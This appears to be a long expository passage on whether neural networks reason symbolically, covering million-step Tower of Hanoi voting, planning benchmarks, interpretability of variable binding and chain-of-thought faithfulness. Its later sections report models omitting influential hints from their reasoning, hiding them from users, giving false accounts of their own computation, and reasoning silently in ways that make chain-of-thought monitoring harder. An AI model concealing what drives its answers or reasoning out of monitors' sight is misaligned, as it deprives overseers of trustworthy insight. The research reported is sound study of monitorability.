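More capable models still have this problem. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle, also reports a sharp collapse in performance when Tower of Hanoi solutions become long enough.

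### A million moves without a mistake

A model that makes occasional errors can still complete a long procedure if something corrects them. Suppose a model answers three times at each move and the majority wins. If each answer is 99.9 percent accurate, two or more of the three are wrong about three times in a million. The chance of a perfect run on ten disks rises from 36 percent to about 99.7 percent.

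Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied this idea to 20 disks, which need 1,048,575 moves. A majority of three would not be enough, because the chance of a perfect run would be only about 4 percent. Their system keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

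1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

If each vote is correct with probability 0.999, accepting a move once it leads by two votes gives a 35 percent chance of a million moves without an error, and requiring a lead of three gives 99.9 percent. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more voting per step.

The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small one that doesn't reason at length before answering. Each call covered a single move. The prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and this procedure:

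- If the last move was not of the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- If it was, make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk.

The model returned a move and the new position, and the system passed the winning answer to the next call. It threw out answers longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since these were more likely to be wrong. The run finished without an error.

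Voting cannot help if the model keeps making the same mistake. On move 10,241, the model sometimes misread the list of disks on a peg and took the bottom disk, 14, for the top one. The correct answer needed 18 rounds of voting to win. If most answers had contained that mistake, the system would have made the wrong move.

Apple also supplied a procedure, but it did not help. Unlike Apple's, Meyerson and colleagues' procedure needs only the last move and the current position, with no nested jobs to remember. Each of their calls also starts afresh, without thousands of tokens of earlier moves that could distract the model. Measuring how much each difference contributes would require an experiment that changes one at a time.

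Whether this system counts as symbolic depends on which part one looks at. An ordinary program runs the loop, counts the votes and stores the position, so the system resembles Kautz's type 2, in which a symbolic program controls the process and calls a network. People also wrote the procedure and decided what counts as one step. But the program can't solve the puzzle itself. It checks that all 20 disks are present but not that a move is legal, and the network applies the procedure from an English description.

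The hybrid label is therefore fair. The experiment refutes the claim that a network's errors must ruin any long procedure. But the network did not organise the procedure itself, and a few lines of code could have made every move. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution, not insight. In early experiments on multiplication, they also let the models break up the problems themselves. With enough voting, the system solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95 percent of those with two six-digit numbers.

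### What people can do without pen and paper

Neither Apple's team nor Lawsen tested people. Marcus writes that people who master the Tower of Hanoi develop more robust solutions, but gives no data. We can still work out which comparisons between people and models would be fair.

With their eyes closed, few people could recite the 255 moves that solve the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi. They would have to keep track of every disk, and working memory is commonly estimated to hold about four items. Most would do much better with the physical puzzle in front of them, because they could see the position after every move. Meyerson and colleagues gave their model the same advantage by putting the current position into each prompt.

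A model that writes a chain of thought, however, can use it as a person uses written notes, and Apple allowed up to 64,000 tokens for it. The fair comparison is with a person who has a notepad, who would be slow but could check each line and correct mistakes. A person without a notepad is more like a model that has to answer directly, since a network can do long serial work only by writing out the steps.

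Human limits weaken the argument that models can't reason because they fail at long procedures. We don't conclude that people can't reason when they lose track of a long calculation in their heads. But people usually know when they need paper, and the models in Apple's study often continued long past their first mistake.

### Planning

Planning is a better test of deliberation than the Tower of Hanoi. The procedure for the Tower of Hanoi fixes every move, while in planning the solver has to choose among many possible actions to find a sequence that leads to the goal.

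Kambhampati's group created PlanBench in 2022 to test this. Its best-known problems come from Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) describes a set of 600 such problems, with three to five blocks each.

Mystery Blocksworld has the same structure as Blocksworld but hides what the words mean. In one version, from *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), the relation "on" becomes "pred7" and the action "stack" becomes "act3". A symbolic planner isn't affected, because it uses only the rules for when an action is allowed and what it changes. A model that relies on familiar stories about blocks should do much worse.

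Early language models did badly on PlanBench, and progress was slow for two years. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, found that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did much better than earlier models but still fell far short of a perfect score. Newer models come much closer. According to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averages about 97 percent across four PlanBench sets, including Mystery Blocksworld.

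*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests language models on 360 new problems of eight kinds, because PlanBench problems are small. The new set includes Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked their plans. The table shows how many problems each model solved, alongside the result for Scorpion Maidu, a symbolic planner that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

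| System | Normal names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Some of the models' correct plans were hundreds of steps long, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. Results like these overturn the view that language models cannot plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems when they were disguised with random names. In four of the eight kinds of problem, it often recognized the familiar problem despite the new names, so memory may have helped there. In the other four it never did, yet it solved only seven fewer.

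Symbolic planners still have advantages. Scorpion Maidu had 30 minutes per problem on a single processor core, while the language models needed large clusters of graphics chips and orders of magnitude more energy. The models also did much worse on some kinds of problem, such as planning the work of planetary rovers, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. When a symbolic planner fails, it normally returns no plan, whereas a language model may return a wrong one.

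*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), from Kambhampati's group, proposes a way to deal with wrong plans. A language model suggests a plan, and an external symbolic program tests each step against the rules. If the plan fails, the model tries again. Dividing the work this way makes sense because checking a plan takes one pass through its steps, while finding one can require a huge search.

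In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) combined o1 with such verifiers. This raised its scores and guaranteed that every plan the system accepted was correct, but not that the system would find a plan. As with an equation solver, the guarantee covers only the rules in the verifier.

The proposal has held up better than the claim in the title of the paper that introduced it. Newer models need the verifier less often, but still can't guarantee that their output is correct. The gain from adding symbolic methods varies between models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, a system built around a formal planning language raised GPT-5-mini's average from 76.6 to 91.6 percent, but made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Flash.

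### A robot that plays the Tower of Hanoi

Robots have to plan and also move accurately. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared three systems that controlled a simulated robot arm, with blocks instead of disks.

- The end-to-end network was π0, a model that turns camera images and a written command into movements. Duggan and colleagues trained it further on 300 demonstrations, and its only command was "Play Towers of Hanoi".
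- The guided network was another copy of π0 that received a correct plan, one instruction at a time.
- The neurosymbolic system learned the rules from 50 demonstrations of stacking blocks. A symbolic planner then worked out the moves and small neural networks carried them out.

| | End-to-end network | Guided network | Neurosymbolic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single move | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
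| Success with three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Success with four blocks (not in training) | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Energy for training | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |
| Energy per three-block game | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ | 0.83 kJ |

The guided network had a perfect plan and still never finished a game, so planning can't have been its problem, though Marcus sees the study as vindication of the Apple paper. Three blocks need seven moves, and if each move succeeds 87 percent of the time, all seven succeed about 38 percent of the time. A success rate of 59.6 percent per move gives about 3 percent, and 99 percent gives 93 percent. These figures are close to the actual scores, so most of the gap between the systems with three blocks comes from how accurately each one picks up and places a block. Duggan and colleagues also attribute the networks' failures mainly to inaccurate movements.

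The four-block result is better evidence for symbols. The first block should go to the right-hand platform when there are three blocks, and to the middle one when there are four. With four blocks, both networks tended to make the three-block move, even the one with the correct instruction, while the symbolic planner worked out a new plan.

Training the neurosymbolic system took about 80 times less energy, roughly a quarter of a kilowatt-hour instead of 19. Much of that saving comes from training small networks on a narrow task instead of adapting a large general one. As Marcus acknowledges, the system was built for this kind of job. It also had a separate detector to locate the blocks.

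Other 2026 results are mixed. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a neural model collects the relevant facts for simulated household tasks and a symbolic search makes the plan. These agents succeeded 90 to 99 percent of the time, and a small model paired with the search was more reliable than much larger models working alone. By contrast, *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) reports that training by trial and reward raised a purely neural robot model's score from 17.3 to 97.6 percent on a standard set of longer tasks. Those tasks differ from the Tower of Hanoi, but the improvement suggests that better training could close much of the gap in Duggan and colleagues' study.

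## Whether networks form symbols of their own

A programmer gives a symbolic planner its variables, but a language model has variables only if training produced them. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that modern networks now roughly match people in abilities that psychologists used to cite as evidence for symbols in the human mind, such as combining familiar ideas and producing new sentences. About 67 percent of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a grammatical structure that occurred nowhere in its training text. Such behaviour therefore no longer shows that a system uses symbols, and researchers have to look inside the network to find out.

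Researchers can record and change the numbers that make up a network's internal activity. Even if some of these numbers take one value when a word names the lover and another when it names the loved one, the network might not use them. In a test called patching, researchers run the network on two inputs, copy one component's activity from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as their theory predicts. They can also switch a component off to see whether the network needs it.

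### Completing a pattern

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested language models on the kind of pattern that Marcus played to infants. A prompt might contain "iac ilege iac", "ptest yi ptest" and then "ks ixe". The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "ks". Other prompts followed ABB. The fragments were random, so the model could not have learned from its training text which of them tend to go together. With two complete examples, Meta's Llama-3.1 70B was right 95 percent of the time.

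This model has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, and every head does a lookup with its own queries, keys and values. Yang and colleagues found three kinds of head that together complete the pattern.

- Abstraction heads, in the early layers, turn a fragment into its role. At the second "iac", they find the matching fragment earlier in the example and pass on mainly its position, "first item", rather than the fragment itself.
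- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, look at the roles that ended the earlier examples and predict that "first item" comes next.
- Retrieval heads, in the late layers, look up the first item of the unfinished example and return "ks".

"First item" works here as a variable whose value is "iac" in one example and "ks" in another. The main test of this account used pairs of prompts with the same answer but different patterns.

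| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | ABA | ABB |
| Unfinished example | ks ixe | ixe ks |
| Correct answer | ks | ks |
| Role of the answer | First item | Second item |

Yang and colleagues copied the activity of the induction heads from prompt 2 into prompt 1. The answer moved towards "ixe", as expected if these heads carried the role "second item". If they had carried the fragment "ks", the answer would have stayed the same. Copying the activity of the abstraction heads had the same effect. The test of the retrieval heads used two prompts with the same pattern but swapped fragments, and showed that these heads carried the fragment itself.

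When Yang and colleagues switched off the most important heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off the least important heads in the same layers had little effect until almost none were left. They also trained a small program to tell ABA from ABB from the heads' output, and it was more than 98 percent accurate on fragments it had not been trained on.

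The researchers tested 13 open models from four families. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models did the task almost perfectly with ten examples and had all three kinds of head. The older GPT-2 models did badly and showed no robust sign of abstraction heads. The same three stages appeared in puzzles about letter sequences and in analogies based on synonyms and antonyms. However, the word analogies often relied on different heads from the other tasks, so the models seem to have learned the same strategy several times instead of learning one general mechanism for applying rules.

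More examples in the prompt seem to strengthen this mechanism rather than create it. Wessel found it active in three model families well before the models became accurate (*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*). When the prompt had a single example, patching in activity from prompts with more examples raised accuracy from 17 to 88 percent.

### What makes a network learn variables

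Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the same two patterns. To measure whether a network used roles, they calculated the average difference between its activity for "first item" and for "second item", then swapped one for the other. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the network gave the answer the opposite pattern requires after the swap.

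| What they varied | Little variety | More variety |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200: flip rate near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Different tokens | 50: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |

Networks with 100 tokens and two rules still answered ordinary test questions correctly, so a network can get the right answers without roles. When Li and Webb kept training such networks long after they became accurate, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. Wu, Geiger and Millière saw a similar progression in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025). Their transformer had to follow chains of up to four assignments, such as a = 5, b = a, c = b. It began by guessing numbers at random, then learned a shortcut that favoured early assignments, and finally learned to trace the chain.

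Li and Webb also trained networks on data in which each token always played the same role, then tested them with the roles reversed. This resembles Marcus's copying experiment, in which the last digit was always 0 in training. Networks with a vocabulary of only 100 tokens failed the test, but networks with large vocabularies passed. This is probably because the roles of 100 tokens are easy to memorise, while with thousands of tokens it is easier to learn the rule.

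The design of the network mattered much less. A plain network without attention reached a flip rate of 100 percent in all five runs, though it took about twice as many training steps as a transformer. This counts against Marcus's expectation that engineers would have to build in the machinery for variables. But Li and Webb's networks were small and the task was simple. The networks reproduced only the abstraction heads of the large models and applied the rule differently.

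### Who is tall?

Real sentences also require a network to track which property belongs to whom. If Alice is friendly and Bob is tall, a model must not answer that Alice is tall. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that the model adds the same abstract tag, a "binding ID", to a person and their attribute. To answer a question about Bob, it retrieves the attribute with Bob's tag. When they swapped the places of the two attributes in the model's internal activity, the model still matched each one to the right person, because each tag had moved with its attribute.

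Addition alone could not bind Mary and John to their roles when one list of numbers had to hold the whole sentence. It works here because a transformer keeps a separate list for each token, so the tags for Bob and Alice stay separate.

Later work made the tags look less abstract. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reports that binding depends on a part of the activity that mainly encodes the order in which people and attributes appear, so Bob's tag amounts to "second in the list". According to *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), models combine this method with two others, although an ordinary program would need only one of the three. The second method looks for the group that contains Bob, and the third uses a pointer that leads directly to "tall".

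A network sometimes has to pack a whole sentence into one list of numbers. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether it then uses something like Smolensky's tensor products. They built a simple formula that binds words to roles by multiplication, fitted it to a network's internal activity, and replaced the activity with the formula's output. When they did this in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS for arithmetic, logic, computer code and three grammar tasks, the model's accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. A version of the formula that recorded which words were present but not their roles did much worse.

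The researchers also used the formula to edit individual parts of the model's internal representation. For −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the pattern for "3 in this position" and added the one for 8, and the model answered −34 instead of −14. When they changed the role of "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the model continued the text as if the economists had been polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3 percent of the time.

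These edits partly answer Fodor's objection that Mary is not really a part of the grid. Each edit changed every number in the list but affected only one word or one role. A part can therefore have its own effects without having a separate place in the list. One weakness of the method is that the researchers have to guess which roles a network uses, and a formula with very detailed roles can fit a network that uses simpler ones.

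### From Dallas to Austin

Reasoning involves more than binding. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for an intermediate step in an inference. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answered "Austin". The model might have memorised this answer, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

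To find out, the researchers trained a more readable stand-in for parts of the network, with 30 million "features" that often respond to a single recognisable concept. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The model also used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin at the same time.

Lindsey and colleagues then changed the features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features made it name other state capitals, and replacing the Texas features with California ones made it answer "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the intermediate step, since neither Texas nor California appears in the question. They caution that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they picked their examples from the successes.

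The case for symbols is weaker here than in the pattern task, because two learned associations, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, would explain the result. Replacing Texas with something other than an American state also took a stronger intervention, whereas a program's variable accepts any value equally easily. The model makes the whole inference in one pass, before it writes anything, so multi-step reasoning doesn't by itself make a network deliberative.

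### Arithmetic without the school method

Arithmetic should be the best place to find rules inside a network, since a few rules cover every case. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four open models answer questions such as 226 − 68 without writing any steps. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, 1.5 percent of that layer's neurons, were enough to produce the right answers. Most responded to a simple numerical pattern. For example, one neuron became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it made all the answers in that range more likely.

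No single hint of this kind gives the answer, but several together can. Suppose another neuron makes answers ending in 8 more likely, because the first number ends in 6 and the number subtracted ends in 8. That leaves 158, 168 and 178. A third neuron that makes answers between 150 and 165 more likely, because the first number is in the 220s and the other in the high 60s, leaves only 158. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to patterns like these, and they call the result a "bag of heuristics", as distinct from a memorised table or the method taught in schools.

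Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a tidier account of addition in three medium-sized models. They found that the models store numbers along a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles that work like clock faces. On a clock with ten hours, moving forward 5 hours from 7 leads to 2, the last digit of 12. The models add two numbers by combining their positions on the helix. The two accounts may be compatible, because neurons that respond to ranges and last digits could be getting their input from a helix.

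Asking a model how it reached an answer doesn't show which account is right. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds numbers such as 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum while another works out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude wrote that it had carried the 1. It probably learned to explain addition from texts written by people, and learned to do addition separately.

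Networks that learn only addition can also miss rare cases. According to *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024), a one-layer transformer trained on five-digit sums failed on cases like 77778 + 22222, where a carry passes through four digits. A program that follows the addition method taught in school gets these sums right as easily as any others.

These results are compatible with the pattern experiments, because completing "ks ixe" only requires a network to copy whatever fills a role, while subtracting 68 from 226 requires it to do something that depends on the values. Marcus asked for a system that can both attach values to variables and apply operations to any value. There is good evidence that networks learn to attach values to variables and copy them, but much less that they learn operations that work on any value.

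### Symbols or an approximation

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network either lacks the structure of thought or merely implements a symbolic system. McCoy, Smolensky and two colleagues favour a third view, which Smolensky proposed in 1988 and which they call "limitivism". It holds that networks implement a symbolic system only approximately. The three possibilities lead to different predictions about values that are unfamiliar or rarely fill a certain role.

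| What the network has learned | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar values or roles |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts tied to particular values | Right | Mostly wrong |
| An approximation to symbols | Mostly right | Less reliable |
| An exact symbolic system | Right | Equally right |

Most of the evidence so far suggests that networks approximate symbolic processing. The abstraction and induction heads pass on some information about the fragment as well as its role, and in the first version of their paper Yang and colleagues concluded that the model probably only approximates the three stages. McCoy and colleagues' edits worked about nine times in ten, but in an exact system they should always work.

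In an even more telling experiment, they trained a small network to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's activity at the full stop. Given GPT-OSS's original activity from its middle layer, the network reconstructed 71 percent of complex sentences word for word. Given the cleaned-up version from the tensor product formula, it reconstructed 96 percent, although it had not been trained on that version. The network had evidently learned to rely on a structure that was present in the original activity but blurred.

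McCoy and colleagues suggest that these imperfections could help networks combine strict structure with the fuzzier, statistical side of language. People's reasoning is not perfectly abstract either, since they find some versions of Wason's card puzzle much easier than others with the same logic. So if a network that only approximates symbols does not count as having them, people might not count either.

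Even approximate symbol processing partly supports Fodor and Pylyshyn. Networks that do well on abstract tasks separate roles from the things that fill them, and Yang and colleagues accept that this can be seen as vindicating the claim that thinking needs some form of symbol processing. But Fodor and Pylyshyn also wanted the mind's basic design to explain why thought is systematic. Li and Webb's networks had the same design whether or not they learned to use roles, so the explanation lies in the data. Griffiths and colleagues add that much of the data comes from symbolic systems such as programming languages. This fits Browning and LeCun's view that people and machines learn symbols by using public ones.

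The most direct way to tell an exact system from an approximation is to test it on values that never appeared in training, as Marcus did with "a blicket is a". Yang and colleagues' test on new fragments was less strict, because the fragments were new to the program that read the heads but not to the language model. In Li and Webb's experiment with 200 training examples, at most 800 of the 10,000 tokens can have appeared in training, so most of the test tokens were new. The network failed, but perhaps only because 200 examples are too few to learn the rule at all. A better test would train a network on many varied examples while keeping a few tokens out of training.

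Networks can have trouble with familiar words in new roles. In tests that McCoy and colleagues cite, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop a consistent structure for the combinations in its training data without being able to extend it to new ones. If so, finding roles and fillers inside a network does not guarantee that it will handle new combinations correctly, and researchers will have to test for both the structure and the ability to extend it.

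## Whether the written steps do the reasoning

People can't easily follow a reasoning model's internal activity as it works on a hard problem, but they can read its chain of thought. The text looks like deliberation, and it may be, with the answer depending on each line. It may also be a loose commentary on work that happens inside the network. Researchers test this by checking whether the text mentions what influenced the answer, and by changing or removing the text to see whether the answer changes.

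### Planted hints

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one option. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint was probably the cause, so an accurate account of the model's reasoning would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

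Claude's chains of thought averaged about 2,060 tokens when they omitted the hint and 1,440 when they mentioned it, so the models were not leaving it out to save space. Further training that rewarded correct answers made mentions more common at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on a harder one.

Newer results look quite different. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open models. The models' thinking acknowledged the hint in nearly nine cases in ten. In 55.4 percent of all cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking but not in its answer to the user, and in about 32 percent it did so in both. It acknowledged the hint only in the answer in 0.5 percent and nowhere in 11.8 percent. The models and hints differed from Chen and colleagues', and the two studies may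 also have counted mentions differently, so neither rate is a fixed property of language models.

These hints are also a limited test of reasoning, because a model can use "The professor thinks it's A" without working anything out or writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the independent evaluator METR used hints too complicated to apply without intermediate steps, and the models nearly always wrote those steps out. When a model leaves out a hint, its text is incomplete, but the working it does show may still be real.

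Models can also produce misleading reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that answered yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" when asked separately, giving a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself this way on 13 percent of question pairs, compared with 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on.

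The same paper looks at solutions that contained a plainly illogical step. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, checked its own solutions in a new conversation, it flagged a step as illogical in all 13 solutions that people had confirmed contained one. But it also flagged 40 of the other 56 solutions, so the result is weak evidence that the model knew the steps were illogical when it wrote them.

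### How people explain their choices

People do no better on some tests of this kind. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study that asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

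Nisbett and Wilson also discussed a 1931 experiment that closely resembles the tests with planted hints. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to hold one and reach the other. They could do it by tying a weight to one cord and swinging it. When people were stuck, the experimenter, Norman Maier, casually brushed against a cord and set it swinging. Most then solved the problem within a minute, but fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord when Maier asked how they had got the idea. One psychology professor said it came from picturing monkeys swinging through trees.

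Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory of why anyone would act that way. Claude seems to have done the same when it said it had "carried the 1" in an addition it had done differently. So we can't deny that a model reasons just because its explanations are unreliable, unless we are willing to deny that people reason too.

The comparison is limited because people gave these explanations afterwards. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people's reports are much more reliable when they think aloud during a task, voicing what is in working memory. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it is closer to thinking aloud. Someone who works out 17 × 24 on paper may not know why they started with 10 × 24, but they still use the 240 they wrote down to get the result.

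### Cutting and corrupting the steps

Researchers have to interfere with the text to find out whether it matters in this way. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this on eight multiple-choice tests. They either cut a model's chain of thought short and made it answer at once, or put a mistake into one step and let it continue from there.

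How much the written steps affected the answer depended heavily on the task. Using the full chain of reasoning instead of none changed the model's answer on more than 60 percent of algebra word problems, but on fewer than 10 percent of school science questions. The model had evidently settled most of the science answers before it wrote anything. Rewording the steps did not lower accuracy, so the model was using their meaning rather than a code hidden in the phrasing.

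*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gives a newer example of reasoning that leaves an earlier bias in place. Four models had to decide how far to trust various sources. They trusted a source with impossible statistics about as much as one with valid statistics, and switching reasoning on did not help. Evans and Stanovich describe the same failure in people, whose deliberation may never intervene to correct an intuition.

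In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), members of Kambhampati's group trained small transformers to solve mazes using written search steps, some of them on steps unrelated to the maze being solved. These networks did about as well as those trained on correct steps. So, at least in small networks on a narrow task, written steps can improve the answers without being a valid argument for them.

Developers can also use training to partly control how closely the text is tied to the answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method of rewarding a model for chains of thought that make its output easier to predict. The method made the written steps more relevant to the final answer, even in models whose chains of thought had not previously been degraded.

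### Dots and vectors

Unrelated steps might help simply by letting the network compute more. A transformer processes every token through all its layers and can use results from earlier tokens when it processes later ones, so even a row of dots adds computation. The dots do not add depth, because no result from the last layer returns to the first. They should help with work that splits into parallel parts, but not with a long series of steps that each depend on the one before.

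Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small transformer to tell whether any three items in a list add up to zero. A list of 14 items has 364 possible triples, which the network can check in any order. The network got 66 percent right when it answered directly and 100 percent when it first wrote a row of dots. But it learned to use the dots only if its training also included suitable written steps.

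Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that filler dots did not improve an ordinary language model's answers, but some newer models do benefit from filler. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer 907 fairly easy competition problems immediately, with no working. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45 percent right. Counting from 1 to 300 before the answer raised this to 51 percent, as did 300 words of nonsense Latin or five copies of the question. Older models such as GPT-4 did not improve.

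Filler can also lower scores. On generated arithmetic, it cut Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53 to 32 percent, while repeating the problem raised it to 68 percent. The benefit of filler is also small compared with that of written reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6 percent of the competition problems when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

A network can also reason in steps without words. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to feed its last internal vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. This keeps the step-by-step loop without the symbols. They replaced the written steps with vectors gradually during training.

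| | Answer only | Written steps | Vector steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 16.5% | 42.9% | 34.1% |
| Logic puzzles that require planning | 76.7% | 77.5% | 97.0% |

The vectors did better on the puzzles, where the network had to find a route through a web of made-up categories. Hao and colleagues think that a vector can keep several routes open, whereas a word commits the network to one. The vectors did worse on mathematics, although they took about a third as many steps. Training also had to start from written steps, which fits Browning and LeCun's idea that silent reasoning grows out of public symbols.

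A looped language model runs its layers several times before it produces each token. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tests two such models, both called Ouro, with four loops and with eight. On most of the eight tasks, the models wrote about the same amount with either number of loops, so the extra internal computation did not replace written reasoning.

### How much fits into one pass

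A simple way to test what written steps contribute is to forbid them and see which problems a model can still solve. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, graded problems by how long they would take a typical student who had qualified for the AIME contest. Without written steps, Opus 4.5 could solve half of the problems that take 3.5 minutes, and the problem length that models could handle at this success rate had been doubling every nine months. The times are rough because Opus 4.5 itself estimated them.

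One problem at about this level asks how many ways there are to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. With the question repeated five times, Opus 4.5 gave the right answer, 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. It got the wrong answer to another problem, which asks how many three-digit multiples of 11 read the same backwards. There are eight, from 121 to 979.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a much bigger jump in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng gives the figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before reached at most about 6 minutes. At the pace Greenblatt measured, models would have reached 40 minutes around the middle of 2028, though the two sets of problems and estimates are not strictly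 comparable.

In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026), Subramani first suspected that Astra had seen the test problems in training, and so made up new questions that require linking several facts. One question asks the model to count the letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, then give the element with that atomic number. Harder versions replace "Belgrade" with a description, such as the last capital city downstream on the Danube. The models had to answer in one word, without writing out any reasoning. Each figure comes from 20 or 50 attempts.

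| Where the question starts | Steps needed | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The city where Einstein was born | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Astra fails on some questions that Subramani estimates a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes. The time a problem takes people is therefore a poor measure of how many steps in a row it needs.

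Both models failed all 20 times they tried to decode a secret message without writing out steps. In this code, each pair of letters stands for the letter halfway between them in the alphabet, so "oy" (15 and 25) means T (20). The solver has to find the rule from one example and apply it to 27 pairs. OpenAI used the same message in 2024 to demonstrate its first reasoning model, which decoded it with a long chain of thought.

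It is unclear why Astra does so much better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) connects reasoning without written steps to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing, and some design changes help too. Subramani, who describes Astra as a looped transformer, thinks greater general ability explains its performance poorly and suspects the loop is responsible. An ordinary transformer cannot retrieve a fact stored in an early layer once it has passed that layer, but a looped one gets another chance. Pretraining and the loop could both contribute.

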